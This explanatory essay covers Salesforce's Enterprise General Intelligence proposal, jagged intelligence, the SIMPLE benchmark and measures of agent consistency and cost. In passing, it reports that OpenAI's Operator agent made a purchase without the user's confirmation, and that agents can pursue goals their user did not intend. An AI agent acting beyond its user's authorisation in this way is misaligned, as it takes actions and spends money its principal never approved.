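# Silvio Savarese on Enterprise General Intelligence and jagged intelligence

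## Who Savarese is and how the proposal arose

Silvio Savarese is an Italian computer scientist who has led AI research at Salesforce, the American business software company, since April 2021. In spring 2025 he proposed Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) as a goal for AI in companies, meaning systems that can carry out complex business tasks and do so reliably. He offered it in place of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Goldman, in *Wanted*, a Fortune newsletter of May 2025, defined as AI that can match or surpass people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Savarese started from the observation that the AI systems then on sale could pass a bar exam but fail to solve a riddle. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had named this "jagged intelligence" the year before, and Salesforce adopted the term.

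A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In Computer Weekly's *Salesforce shifts focus from AI models to agentic AI*, Savarese described this as learning "to auto-complete text". An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data, so that it can look up an order or process a return as well as talk about one. Savarese says an agent has four parts: a memory, a reasoning component, a means of acting on other systems, and an interface such as text or voice. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples.

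Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When the best models come close to a perfect score, researchers write a harder benchmark. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* argues that this habit keeps everyone focused on the newest and hardest test, so few people go back to check the easy tasks.

### A career in vision and robotics

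Savarese became known for his work in computer vision. He told Salesforce in an interview that his early research modelled how a person looks at a photograph and identifies what is in it. He took a doctorate in electrical engineering at the California Institute of Technology and taught at the University of Michigan from 2008 to 2013. He then moved to Stanford, where he gained tenure in 2017 and also directed the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research. The dates of his academic posts come from *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, published by Sea, a Singapore internet company on whose board he has sat since August 2024. The encyclopedia entry *Silvio Savarese* credits him with a 2011 book on recognising objects in three dimensions, written with Derek Hoiem, and with JR-2, a 2018 robot that used neural networks to infer the intentions of people around it. Before his academic career, he designed adventure games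 with his father, according to his Salesforce biography.

Savarese gave up his tenured post at Stanford in April 2021 to join Salesforce, where he is executive vice president and chief scientist. He stayed on at Stanford as an adjunct professor.

In 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Savarese to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 experts will publish a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. His term runs to February 2029. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists him under Italy. Members serve in a personal capacity, so he does not represent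 his employer.

### What Salesforce sells, and why an agent's mistakes matter to it

Salesforce's main business is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds a company's records of its customers, sales and service cases. Salesforce's customers use its Agentforce product to design and run AI agents that work with those records. Within Agentforce, the Atlas Reasoning Engine finds the relevant information and determines what to do with it. The Trust Layer scans both the incoming request and the model's reply for harmful content and removes personal data. Customers can also bar an agent from particular actions. According to a Salesforce-sponsored episode of the podcast AI & I from Dreamforce 2025, the company's conference, more than 13,000 businesses were using Salesforce's AI.

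One of those customers, the tax and bookkeeping firm 1-800Accountant, put an Agentforce agent on its website chat and let it draw on customer data, internal guidebooks and the US tax authority's website. Salesforce's *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* reports that the agent resolved 70% of chats during tax season with no appointment, case or phone call afterwards. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and because it counts any chat without human follow-up as resolved, it may include customers who got a wrong answer about a tax deadline and didn't realize it.

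The example shows fairly plainly why a CRM company worries about errors. The agent deals with a paying customer in the firm's name, often with no employee watching, and it may change a record or start a transaction. Savarese contrasted such agents with consumer AI in *From Hype to Trust* (2025), a Salesforce article published under his name. People forgive a poor restaurant recommendation, he wrote, but a business agent's mistake can cost revenue, break a process or damage a customer relationship. The failures Salesforce describes are often small. An agent summarises a long support case correctly and then recommends an irrelevant product, or it quotes a policy word for word from an outdated version. Itai Asseo, a senior director in Savarese's group, told VentureBeat that customers have "a very low tolerance" for inaccurate answers when the data are their own. These accounts show the kind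 of harm at stake, but none gives figures for how often such errors happen or what they cost.

Savarese's argument for EGI is also an argument for buying from Salesforce. In the article just mentioned, he told readers that their EGI is "probably ahead of the game" if they use, among other things, two Salesforce products, Data Cloud and the Atlas Reasoning Engine. Savarese (2025) made much the same case about trust in *In AI we trust?*, a sponsored post on the technology site GeekWire. In *Less Hallucinations, More Trust*, the company promised to be "delivering EGI now", a few paragraphs after admitting that it still had a lot of work to do to achieve it. This commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to want independent evidence.

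### The proposal, from February to May 2025

The idea of jagged intelligence came before that of Enterprise General Intelligence. Salesforce's researchers published the post *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise*, which does not use the phrase Enterprise General Intelligence, in early 2025, together with SIMPLE, a set of easy puzzles for measuring jaggedness. They most likely did so in February, because they tested o3-mini, which OpenAI had released at the end of January. The work does not seem to have been mainly Savarese's, since Apolo, an AI vendor, cites the puzzles on its blog as "Ginart et al., 2025".

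Savarese supplied it a few weeks later. The Salesforce post *How Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) Will Form a New Business Imperative* is in his own voice, and in it he thanks Karen Semone and Peter Schwartz, the company's chief futurist. It presents EGI as "a new term we're proposing". Doyen Sahoo, a director in the same research group, also told an interviewer for Salesforce that Savarese coined the term. Savarese had "just released" the post when he gave the press interview *What is Enterprise General Intelligence?* (2025), which the site Hi-Network carried on 3 April, so the post dates from the end of March or the very start of April.

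On 1 May, Salesforce (2025) announced a batch of research under the heading of jagged intelligence: the SIMPLE puzzles, a simulated CRM workplace for testing agents called CRMArena, several new models, and filters against harmful or manipulated input. The same day it published *From Hype to Trust*, in which Savarese described EGI as a category he had "recently introduced". From then on, Salesforce presented jaggedness as a problem and used the term EGI for AI that had overcome it.

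### What he said about AGI

According to VentureBeat, Savarese said at the press conference before the May announcement that businesses were not waiting for the "distant, illusory future" of superintelligent machines. In the milder written version, businesses "aren't waiting around for this technology to arrive". Three weeks later he told Goldman that AGI was "a moving target" and very hard to define, because someone always introduces a new task. He repeated this view in his year-end essay (in its Asian edition, Salesforce's *Beyond the AI Hype*, 2026), where he called AGI "ill-defined" and wrote that it shifts "with every benchmark we conquer".

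The complaint that AGI is far away is hard to square with the complaint that nobody can say what it is, because calling it distant requires at least a rough idea of where it comes in AI's development. Savarese gave such an idea in the April interview, when he divided that development into five waves: predictive systems, copilots (assistants that help a person with a task), agents, robotics and finally AGI. EGI falls between agents and robotics. He put AGI last because present systems know the world only "through books". Once AI begins to experience the world through robots, he said, "we open the door to AGI".

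The view that AGI requires a body is a roboticist's, and Savarese's claim that AGI is remote depends on it. He adds this requirement to the usual meaning of the term. The definition that Goldman used covers cognitive tasks and does not require a body, so someone who accepts that definition can think AGI is much closer than Savarese does without disagreeing with him about any existing system.

Savarese did not reject AGI entirely. In the post that introduced EGI, he wrote that AGI "principles" were already changing how businesses operate, and in May he listed them as reasoning, adaptability and autonomy. Salesforce had been more positive about AGI not long before. In January 2024 it published *Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by two of its own thinkers, subtitled "Casting a Vision for a Better Future".

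Savarese instead proposed a goal that would not shift. He told Goldman that EGI is far easier to establish than AGI because one can measure it on two axes: how well a system solves complex business problems, and how consistently it does so. "It's not about solving STEM questions and theorems," he said. The claim is plausible, since a company knows what a correctly handled refund looks like and can check for one without settling the nature of intelligence. But the two axes define a goal only once someone sets a required level on each, and in 2025 no one had. According to the April interview itself, new benchmarks must come first, and Savarese complained in it that developers were evaluating models on "the AGI benchmark, not the EGI benchmark". He came closest to giving a number in the year-end essay, where he wrote that 90% accuracy would not do and that business requires 99%, but he did not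 say on which tasks.

### The "north star" of 2026

In that April interview, Savarese also suggested that EGI systems could emerge in six to 12 months, or between October 2025 and April 2026. He said the agents Salesforce was then deploying could "do simple things" but could not yet manage complex reasoning or long tasks.

On 25 March 2026, when the period covered by his forecast was almost over, Savarese held another press conference. He said there that EGI "is our true north star for 2026 and 2027", as the trade magazine CIO reported in *Salesforce AI Research identifies trends shaping agentic AI* (2026). Salesforce did not announce that day that any system had reached EGI, and Savarese had in effect given himself up to 21 more months.

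The next day Salesforce launched AI Foundry, a programme that brings its researchers together with selected customers and academic partners to turn research into products faster. It has three lines of work. The first is simulation, in which agents practise on thousands of invented business cases before they work with real customers. The second is communication between the agents of different companies, including negotiation. The third is "ambient intelligence", AI that runs in the background of a meeting or workflow and offers help without being asked.

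The programme also marks a shift in focus from models to the systems around them. In the jagged-intelligence post of early 2025, researchers asked whether better models would be less jagged. By March 2026 Savarese held that the problems that matter to businesses "live at the system level", in how memory, reasoning, data and interface work together around a model, which is the part Salesforce builds. In *EGI Is Our True North Star*, written for the trade site Salesforce Ben, Semjonova described what Salesforce could gain. It now keeps its clients' records, but it would become a company whose software acts and decides for them without an explicit instruction each time.

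Salesforce has kept using the term. Its *A Global Voice in AI* calls Savarese the architect of the company's EGI "vision". On 3 December 2026, eight months after the latest date in the April 2025 forecast, Salesforce (2026) published its programme for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and invited people in Sydney to its booth to hear "how we're evolving enterprise general intelligence". The listed papers address familiar problems in agent research, such as how to divide work among several models and how to test an agent without spending thousands of dollars.

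## What jagged intelligence means and how Salesforce measured it

The word "jagged" came into the discussion of AI through a study of management consultants. In September 2023, researchers at Harvard Business School and elsewhere released a working paper about 758 Boston Consulting Group employees who did realistic consulting work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), the version later published in Organization Science, reports that on 18 tasks within GPT-4's ability, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of the work and were about 25% faster. GPT-4 made them worse at one further task, a brand strategy question whose answer depended on hints in interview notes as well as figures in a spreadsheet. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of consultants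 got it right without AI, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to prompting. GPT-4 had handled the numbers correctly but missed the hints, and the consultants trusted it.

The researchers called the boundary between tasks where GPT-4 improved people's work and tasks where it made their work worse a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. They chose the brand task because they expected GPT-4 to fail on it, so the study shows that such tasks occur in ordinary consulting work, but not how common they are.

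On 25 July 2024, Karpathy applied "jagged" to the models themselves in *Jagged Intelligence*, a post on X. He wrote that they could solve complex maths problems but ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and could recognise thousands of kinds of dog and flower but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consulting study, replied three minutes later with a link to the study, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) concludes that the study probably inspired Karpathy's term.

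The original consulting study measured people working with AI, and its difficult task was hard by human standards. Karpathy was writing about a model on its own, failing at things a child can do. Salesforce adopted his sense of the term.

### Why one skill predicts so little about the next

Karpathy wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, built on his contrast between people and AI in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She wrote that one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar ones in humans but does not in AI.

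Examinations depend on that correlation. A bar exam covers a small part of what a lawyer does, and it works because a person who can answer its questions can usually do the related work too. Mitchell argues that tests designed for people rest on hidden assumptions about the candidate, for instance that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. A language model's training data may have included the test questions or similar ones. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

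A model can also reach right answers for wrong reasons. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions with high accuracy, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them. A score earned that way doesn't reliably predict how the network will do on other photographs. In another of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't change the total of 190, but the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered this way.

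Mitchell thinks these failures arguably come from the intrinsic limits of networks trained to mimic human language. Karpathy, by contrast, had earlier written that the flaws were "not fundamental issues". He mainly blamed the models' poor knowledge of what they do and do not know, which he expected better training to improve. Later evidence partly supports him. In April, Metz (2026) reported in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. He also reported a newer one. A software engineer told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk. Fixing famous examples, however many, does not refute Mitchell's view, because a developer can fix each one without making skills carry over better to neighbouring tasks.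 Her view would be much weaker if new examples became hard to find.

Metz also gives a more practical cause. AI companies improve models by having them work through thousands of problems and rewarding the methods that succeed, which suits maths and programming because a computer can check the answers. Skills without such a check improve more slowly. Nobody has yet established how much each cause contributes in a large model, because researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task needs or whether the model computes them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) avoided this problem by using a small network and an artificial task with two known stages. The network learned the first stage unevenly, which explained only part of its failures at the second.

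### The SIMPLE puzzles

Salesforce's concept of jaggedness concerns whether AI can "perform consistently on simpler tasks" that people manage without special training. The company contrasts this with top-line capability, its term for accuracy on ever more difficult tasks such as medical exams and maths olympiads. Its researchers knew of only one benchmark for jaggedness, SimpleBench. The makers of SimpleBench keep its questions private so that models cannot train on them, which also made it difficult for Salesforce to test older models. So the researchers made SIMPLE, a public set of 225 questions. They intended each question to be solvable by at least 10% of high school students, given a pen, unlimited paper and an hour.

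One of the questions alters an old puzzle. In the usual version, a man must get a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat that holds only him and one other thing. If he leaves them alone together, the fox will eat the chicken or the chicken will eat the corn. The solution takes seven crossings, including one to bring the chicken back. In SIMPLE's version, the boat holds the man and three other things, so he can take everything across in one trip. Salesforce printed the answers of two reasoning models, and both gave the seven-crossing solution. One wrote that it was assuming room for one item at a time, "the usual constraint", although the boat in the question had room for all three.

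Another SIMPLE question reverses the riddle about where Christmas comes before Thanksgiving, to which the answer is "in the dictionary". The reversed question is where Thanksgiving comes before Christmas, and the answer is "on the calendar". OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both answered "in the dictionary", even though o3-mini's written-out reasoning included the observation that C precedes T. The same model on a setting that allows more reasoning, o3-mini-high, spent 49 seconds on the question instead of 34 and got it right.

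Salesforce tracked jaggedness over time by taking the best score so far as GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each came out. Reasoning models improved the score by "~30%", but Salesforce does not state whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. A starting score of 40%, for example, would rise to 70% in the first case and 52% in the second. The researchers suggested that reasoning models do better because they can check their work before they answer. They still found SIMPLE "far from saturated" and thought progress on hard tasks was outpacing progress in "worst-case scenarios". These results date from early 2025 and include no later models.

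### How easy the questions are, and who chose them

A 10% pass rate is a strange standard for an easy question, because a puzzle that nine in ten students can't solve in an hour would meet it. Salesforce adds that most of the questions are easier than the rule requires, and the river crossing plainly is. But *SIMPLE*, Salesforce's documentation for the dataset, calls the 10% rule a "design principle" and gives no pass rate from actual students. In one of its examples, the solver must move two of eight matchsticks to form two equal squares. Salesforce concedes that this is less trivial than the river crossing. The matchsticks are drawn with exclamation marks and underscores, so a model might fail because it misreads the picture.

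The selection of the questions worries me less in any single case than the rule does, and more for the set as a whole.

Salesforce's researchers wrote that a good benchmark for jaggedness should focus on problems that people find fairly easy but AI models still get wrong. The documentation describes the 225 questions as a preliminary subsample, with a larger set to be released alongside a technical report, but it does not explain how the researchers chose them. If they kept questions because the models of the day got them wrong, low scores are to be expected and are weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Such a selection could also inflate the 30% gain, because almost any newer model would avoid some of the mistakes peculiar to an older one.

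*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides better-controlled evidence of the kind of failure in the river puzzle. The researchers took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. In one, chameleons of three colours live on an island, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third. The original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, which can never all end up the same colour, though proving this takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple and 15 yellow, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon. OpenAI's o1 solved 86.7% of the original puzzles and 59.8% of the easy versions, while the newer o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%. Because each easy puzzle is paired with a hard one, the comparison does not depend on a guess about what high school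 students can do.

Malek and colleagues suspected that the models were reciting solutions to the original puzzles. To check, they retold 64 of the easy versions in a new setting, with football fans in place of chameleons, and every model they tested did better than it had on the easy versions before retelling. On these 64 puzzles, o1 scored 77% on the originals, 50% on the easy versions and 59% on the retold ones. Retelling recovered 9 of the 27 points o1 had lost, so memorised wording seems to be only part of the explanation. Few customers will ask an altered version of a famous puzzle, but the researchers also tested simple tasks that are closer to office work. o1 counted words almost perfectly in paragraphs of a few hundred words, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more different words in texts of at least 2,000 words.

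Scores on easy questions have risen sharply since Salesforce's test. On SimpleBench, the private benchmark, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 76.4%. By late 2026 the best model, Claude Fable, had reached 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for people, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The human figure comes from only nine participants, so the 1.8-point gap means very little. SIMPLE's results from early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how current models handle easy questions.

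### Uneven across tasks or variable across runs

An agent may also process a return correctly on Monday and get an identical one wrong on Tuesday. This is a different fault from the jaggedness in the consulting study, where Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of "systematic differences" between tasks. Salesforce blurs the two. In its May 2025 announcement, it applied "jagged intelligence" to the gap between a model's raw intelligence and its "consistent, real-world performance". In a later article, it treated the holiday riddle as a case of "inconsistency", although a model that answers "in the dictionary" every time is consistently wrong.

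Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a measure that keeps the two apart. They run an agent several times on each task and record p, the share of runs in which it succeeds. Outcome consistency is then the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

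Suppose agent A always passes six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while agent B passes each of the ten tasks 60% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 60%. Each of A's tasks contributes 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. Each of B's tasks contributes (1.2 − 1)², so its outcome consistency is 0.04. If a company picks one of the ten tasks at random and needs it done correctly five times in a row, A has a 60% chance of succeeding. B's chance is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, if its runs are independent.

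If the four tasks A fails are easy and the six it passes are hard, A is jagged but perfectly consistent. B is equally good at every task, so it is not jagged, but it is very inconsistent. Either agent could score 60% on SIMPLE. Telling them apart would require running each question several times and calculating a separate success rate for each. SimpleBench's makers do run every question five times, but the average they publish doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of agent.

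In a footnote to the post that introduced SIMPLE, Salesforce's researchers wrote that jaggedness measures capability "or, more precisely, lack thereof". Savarese's EGI framework puts capability and consistency on separate axes, and by that description a poor SIMPLE score belongs on the capability axis. Making Agent A more consistent would not help, because it needs to learn four more tasks.

Savarese could reply that whether an agent is consistent depends on what counts as the same task. The economist Joshua Gans notes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip a model's performance in ways that are hard to predict. If an agent always handles "cancel my subscription" correctly and always fails on "end my plan", a researcher who treats these as two tasks will find it jagged but perfectly consistent. The company that runs the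 agent can't control how customers phrase their requests, so it sees unpredictable results on one kind of request. Rabanser and colleagues count this sensitivity to wording as a third property, called prompt robustness.

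## What Enterprise General Intelligence means and why consistency should count

Savarese uses "consistency" more broadly than the researchers who measure it do. In the Salesforce post that introduced EGI, he defined EGI as business AI that "excels in both capability and consistency", performs reliably in complex situations and fits into a company's existing systems.

Savarese defines capability as the ability to do complex research and operational work. A capable system can reason through business rules, work with several software systems, write new material, learn from feedback and change course when conditions change. Consistency means producing reliable and predictable results, integrating with existing systems and strictly following the company's rules. He also counts the absence of jaggedness as consistency, although his own researchers had treated jaggedness as a lack of capability.

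Savarese plots the two as axes of a "Capability-Consistency Matrix" and names the four resulting types after kinds of athlete.

| Type | Capability | Consistency | Savarese's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Low | Low | A weekend tennis player. Early systems with little business value |
| Prodigy | High | Low | A gifted but unpredictable footballer. Impressive on complex tasks, hard to depend on |
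| Workhorse | Low | High | A team player who does one job perfectly. Some traditional software |
| Champion | High | High | An Olympic champion. The goal for EGI |

His main example is a financial analyst preparing an outlook report on a company that is going public. Existing models, he wrote, can gather information from documents and the web and draft the report, but because they are jagged, someone has to check it meticulously. An EGI system would also look for further evidence, revise or discard its first conclusions, and keep working until it had solved the research problem. Most of these improvements are extra capabilities, but consistency also matters because it determines how much checking the analyst still has to do.

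Savarese expects three phases of training to produce such systems. Pre-training on general data gives a model language and basic reasoning, fine-tuning teaches it about an industry or business function, and "ultra-fine tuning" adapts it to one company. Under his readiness framework, the company must meanwhile prepare its infrastructure, risk governance and staff skills. For risk governance, it should sort tasks by how serious a mistake would be and decide how confident an agent must be to act alone.

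### The argument in four premises

Savarese has not set out his case step by step, but four premises recur in what he and Salesforce have published.

1. Errors cost a business more than they cost a consumer. Savarese called business AI "a mission-critical tool that requires unwavering predictability", according to AIM Research's *Jagged Intelligence Is What’s Wrong With Enterprise AI According to Salesforce*.
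2. A capable but inconsistent system is therefore "useless" to a business, "regardless of its peak performance", as he wrote in the post that introduced EGI.
3. Rising capability will not bring consistency by itself. In March 2026 he said that although models keep growing, "their performance is fundamentally saturating", as *Salesforce AI Research identifies trends shaping agentic AI* reported.
4. Purpose-built systems will bring it. When Salesforce launched its AI Foundry programme, it claimed that "only fit-for-purpose business systems" can handle what companies demand.

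Settling the claims about rising capability and purpose-built systems requires test results. The other two claims depend on the consequences of mistakes and who is there to catch them.

### Do errors cost a business more?

AI mistakes have hurt businesses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which cited nonexistent works and included an invented court quotation. It also mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had said.

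In the Air Canada case, though, the person who relied on the wrong answer was a consumer. Savarese compares a minor consumer error, a poor restaurant recommendation, with a serious business one, but the harm an error does depends more on the task than on whether the user is a company. Someone who gets a wrong drug dose from a chatbot may be harmed far more than a company that gets a dull slogan. Rabanser and colleagues include a consumer case among their examples of AI failures: OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

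Two features of business do support Savarese. A company runs the same agent on thousands of cases, so an error rate that one person would barely notice can affect many customers. An agent that handles 10,000 returns a month and gets 2% wrong makes 200 mistakes. A company also has to treat like cases alike. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. A single customer would see only one of those answers, but the airline could face complaints, and perhaps a legal claim, from those it turned down. This second problem comes from inconsistency itself, and it is a better reason than the restaurant tip for a business to care about consistency.

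### When an inconsistent agent still pays

Whether an unreliable agent is useless is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose it succeeds on a share p of its tasks, each success gains the company G, and each failure loses it L. If nobody checks the work, the average result per task is

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). Suppose a success gains the company $5 and a failure loses it $95. The agent must then succeed more than 95% of the time for the company to benefit. At 80%, the company gains an average of $4 per task from successes and loses $19 from failures, for an average net loss of $15 per task.

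Now suppose an employee checks every result for $1 and catches every error before it does harm. The company keeps the $4, pays $1 and earns $3 a task from the same agent. With this check, the agent is worth using at any success rate above 20%. The company should stop checking only when errors would cost it less than $1 a task on average, at a success rate above about 98.9%.

Savarese's premise therefore holds for unattended work where mistakes are expensive, and it fails where people can review the work easily and well. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability, because a person approves the code before it takes effect. Savarese's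 financial analyst is in a similar position, since checking a draft carefully can still be less work than writing one.

Review has limits too. With the agent at 80%, the profit disappears if a check costs $4, or if the $1 check misses more than about 16% of the errors. Either could easily happen. Salesforce itself has written that poor AI output left employees spending hours checking the work of agents that were supposed to save them time. In the Boston Consulting Group study, many consultants trusted GPT-4's wrong answer to the brand question.

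### What consistency adds to accuracy

The break-even formula includes a success rate but no measure of consistency, which at first suggests that a company should care only about accuracy.

Agents A and B are both right 60% of the time, but A always passes the same six tasks out of ten, while B may pass or fail any of them. With the same illustrative figures and no checking, each loses the company $350 on average over the ten tasks. But repeated testing would reveal which six tasks A can do, and the company could then give A only those and earn $30. It can't do the same with B, because B might fail any task.

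Rabanser and colleagues use this difference to answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent. But two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, which matters because a company can debug failures that always occur on the same tasks, or keep the agent off those tasks.

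This is a stronger argument for consistency than Savarese's claim about uselessness, because it explains why consistency is worth paying for even when accuracy stays the same. It also supports a more favorable view of the Workhorse than his. Agent A is a Workhorse when restricted to its six tasks, and it makes money, whereas Savarese says such systems have limited potential because they meet only a fraction of a business's needs.

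### A goal without a threshold

Published criticism of EGI as a concept is scarce. The closest to a named critic is Alecia Wall, an analyst at Keenan Vision, but Wall's *Two Axes, Three Big Bets* (2026) supports the two axes: "Capability without consistency is a demo. Consistency without capability is a flowchart." Wall doubts only whether AI Foundry will be a real change of direction or "a rebranding exercise". Comparing Salesforce's own texts raises more serious objections, because they differ on whether EGI exists yet, how general it is and what people are still needed for. Research on AI agents in general raises two more, one about what "consistency" covers and one about agents that are consistently wrong.

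Savarese told Goldman that EGI was far easier to establish than AGI, but his definition requires a system to "excel" on both axes without setting a threshold. As a result, Salesforce has been unable to settle whether EGI exists. The post that introduced EGI described Champions as "already beginning to emerge today", but *What is Enterprise General Intelligence?*, published days later, reported that EGI was not yet feasible. In November, Salesforce's *Future-proof your business with EGI-readiness* (2025) still told customers that EGI "is coming".

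Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" (the users, inputs and conditions the claim covers) and evidence. Savarese's definition includes none of these. AGI now has a more exact standard than he allowed for, and EGI has nothing comparable. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers a quantifiable framework that defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", though people can dispute that standard.

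The best reply is that a single threshold would be a mistake. The break-even rate for resetting a password is much lower than for approving a loan, and Savarese's readiness framework lets each company set its own threshold. But EGI would then have to be judged separately for each agent and each job. A company might have it for password resets and be years away from it for contract negotiations, so Salesforce could not give a single date for its arrival.

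### Too many meanings

Savarese's consistency axis combines several properties, and an agent can have some without the others. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can predict its own failures) and safety (how much harm its failures do), and measure them with twelve metrics. Even repeated runs can differ in several ways. An agent may reach the same result through different actions each time, which makes its work hard to audit. It may also use 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task.

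An agent could be steady in all these respects and still break the company's rules. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Savarese puts obedience to rules on the same axis as predictable results, so a high score on that axis could hide such an agent too. His two axes also overlap, since his description of capability includes the ability to "execute reliably" and connecting to other software counts towards both.

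In his defence, a manager choosing between agents may want a simple chart, and Rabanser and colleagues also average three of their four dimensions into one number. But they also publish the score for each dimension, so a manager can see which one is weak.

The word "general" is harder to explain, because Savarese wrote that EGI "isn't about creating a single 'general' system", and he expects companies to run many specialised agents. In his matrix, the worst type is called "Generalist". Yet Semjonova described EGI as AI that can act across a whole company, "not just in narrow use cases".

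One solution is to call the agents general as a group. Uttamchandani, a vice president at the security company Palo Alto Networks, defines EGI in the talk *The Autonomic Journey* as "a federated system of autonomous agents" that share an up-to-date picture of the company. This explains the name, but consistency is harder to achieve when several agents share a job. If a job passes through five agents that each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, the whole job succeeds only 77% of the time. Pan and colleagues warn that agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so a company can't safely rely on that calculation.

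Others use the term without Savarese's emphasis on consistency. Prem Natarajan, chief scientist of the bank Capital One, defines EGI mainly by autonomy in *The AGI debate is misguided. The bigger potential is Enterprise General Intelligence* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). EGI would respond to a supply problem by rerouting orders and renegotiating contracts without waiting for a person. Consistency is not among the five core capabilities he lists. He also expects EGI to be a form of superintelligence, whereas Savarese had dismissed superintelligence as a distant illusion.

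### Who checks the work

Salesforce promised in *From Hype to Trust* that EGI would deliver outcomes "without human intervention", but in *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* it described a future "with humans at the helm". The first post on EGI suggests a way to reconcile the two, by varying the amount of oversight with the context, the agent's confidence and the consequences of a mistake. Savarese was more specific in his interview with Computer Weekly, where he said an agent should assess its own confidence so that a person can check the decisions it is less sure of.

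This is a good answer as long as the agent can identify the tasks it is likely to get wrong. If the agent that succeeds 80% of the time flags 30 of every 100 tasks for the $1 check, and those 30 include all 20 failures, the company earns $3.70 a task, compared with $3 if it checks everything. If the agent misses just one failure, the company earns $2.75 a task.

Human oversight also weakens the claim that inconsistent systems are useless. That claim depends on agents working unattended, and a Prodigy might do well enough on any task that Savarese hands back to a person.

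### Consistently wrong

An agent that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent can be consistent, robust and well aware of its own limits and still pursue goals that its user did not intend. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, express the difference with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

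Bias is the steady part of the error, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes from run to run. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Agent B has an error of 0.4 on every task, and 0.24 of that is variance. On the four tasks that agent A always fails, its error is 1, all of it from bias.

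Variance can be the easier fault to fix. If B attempts a task five times independently and the company takes the majority result, its success rate rises from 60% to about 68%, and more attempts would raise it further. Repeated attempts wouldn't help A with its four failures. This method works better for drafts and decisions than for actions such as refunds, which the agent can't carry out five times.

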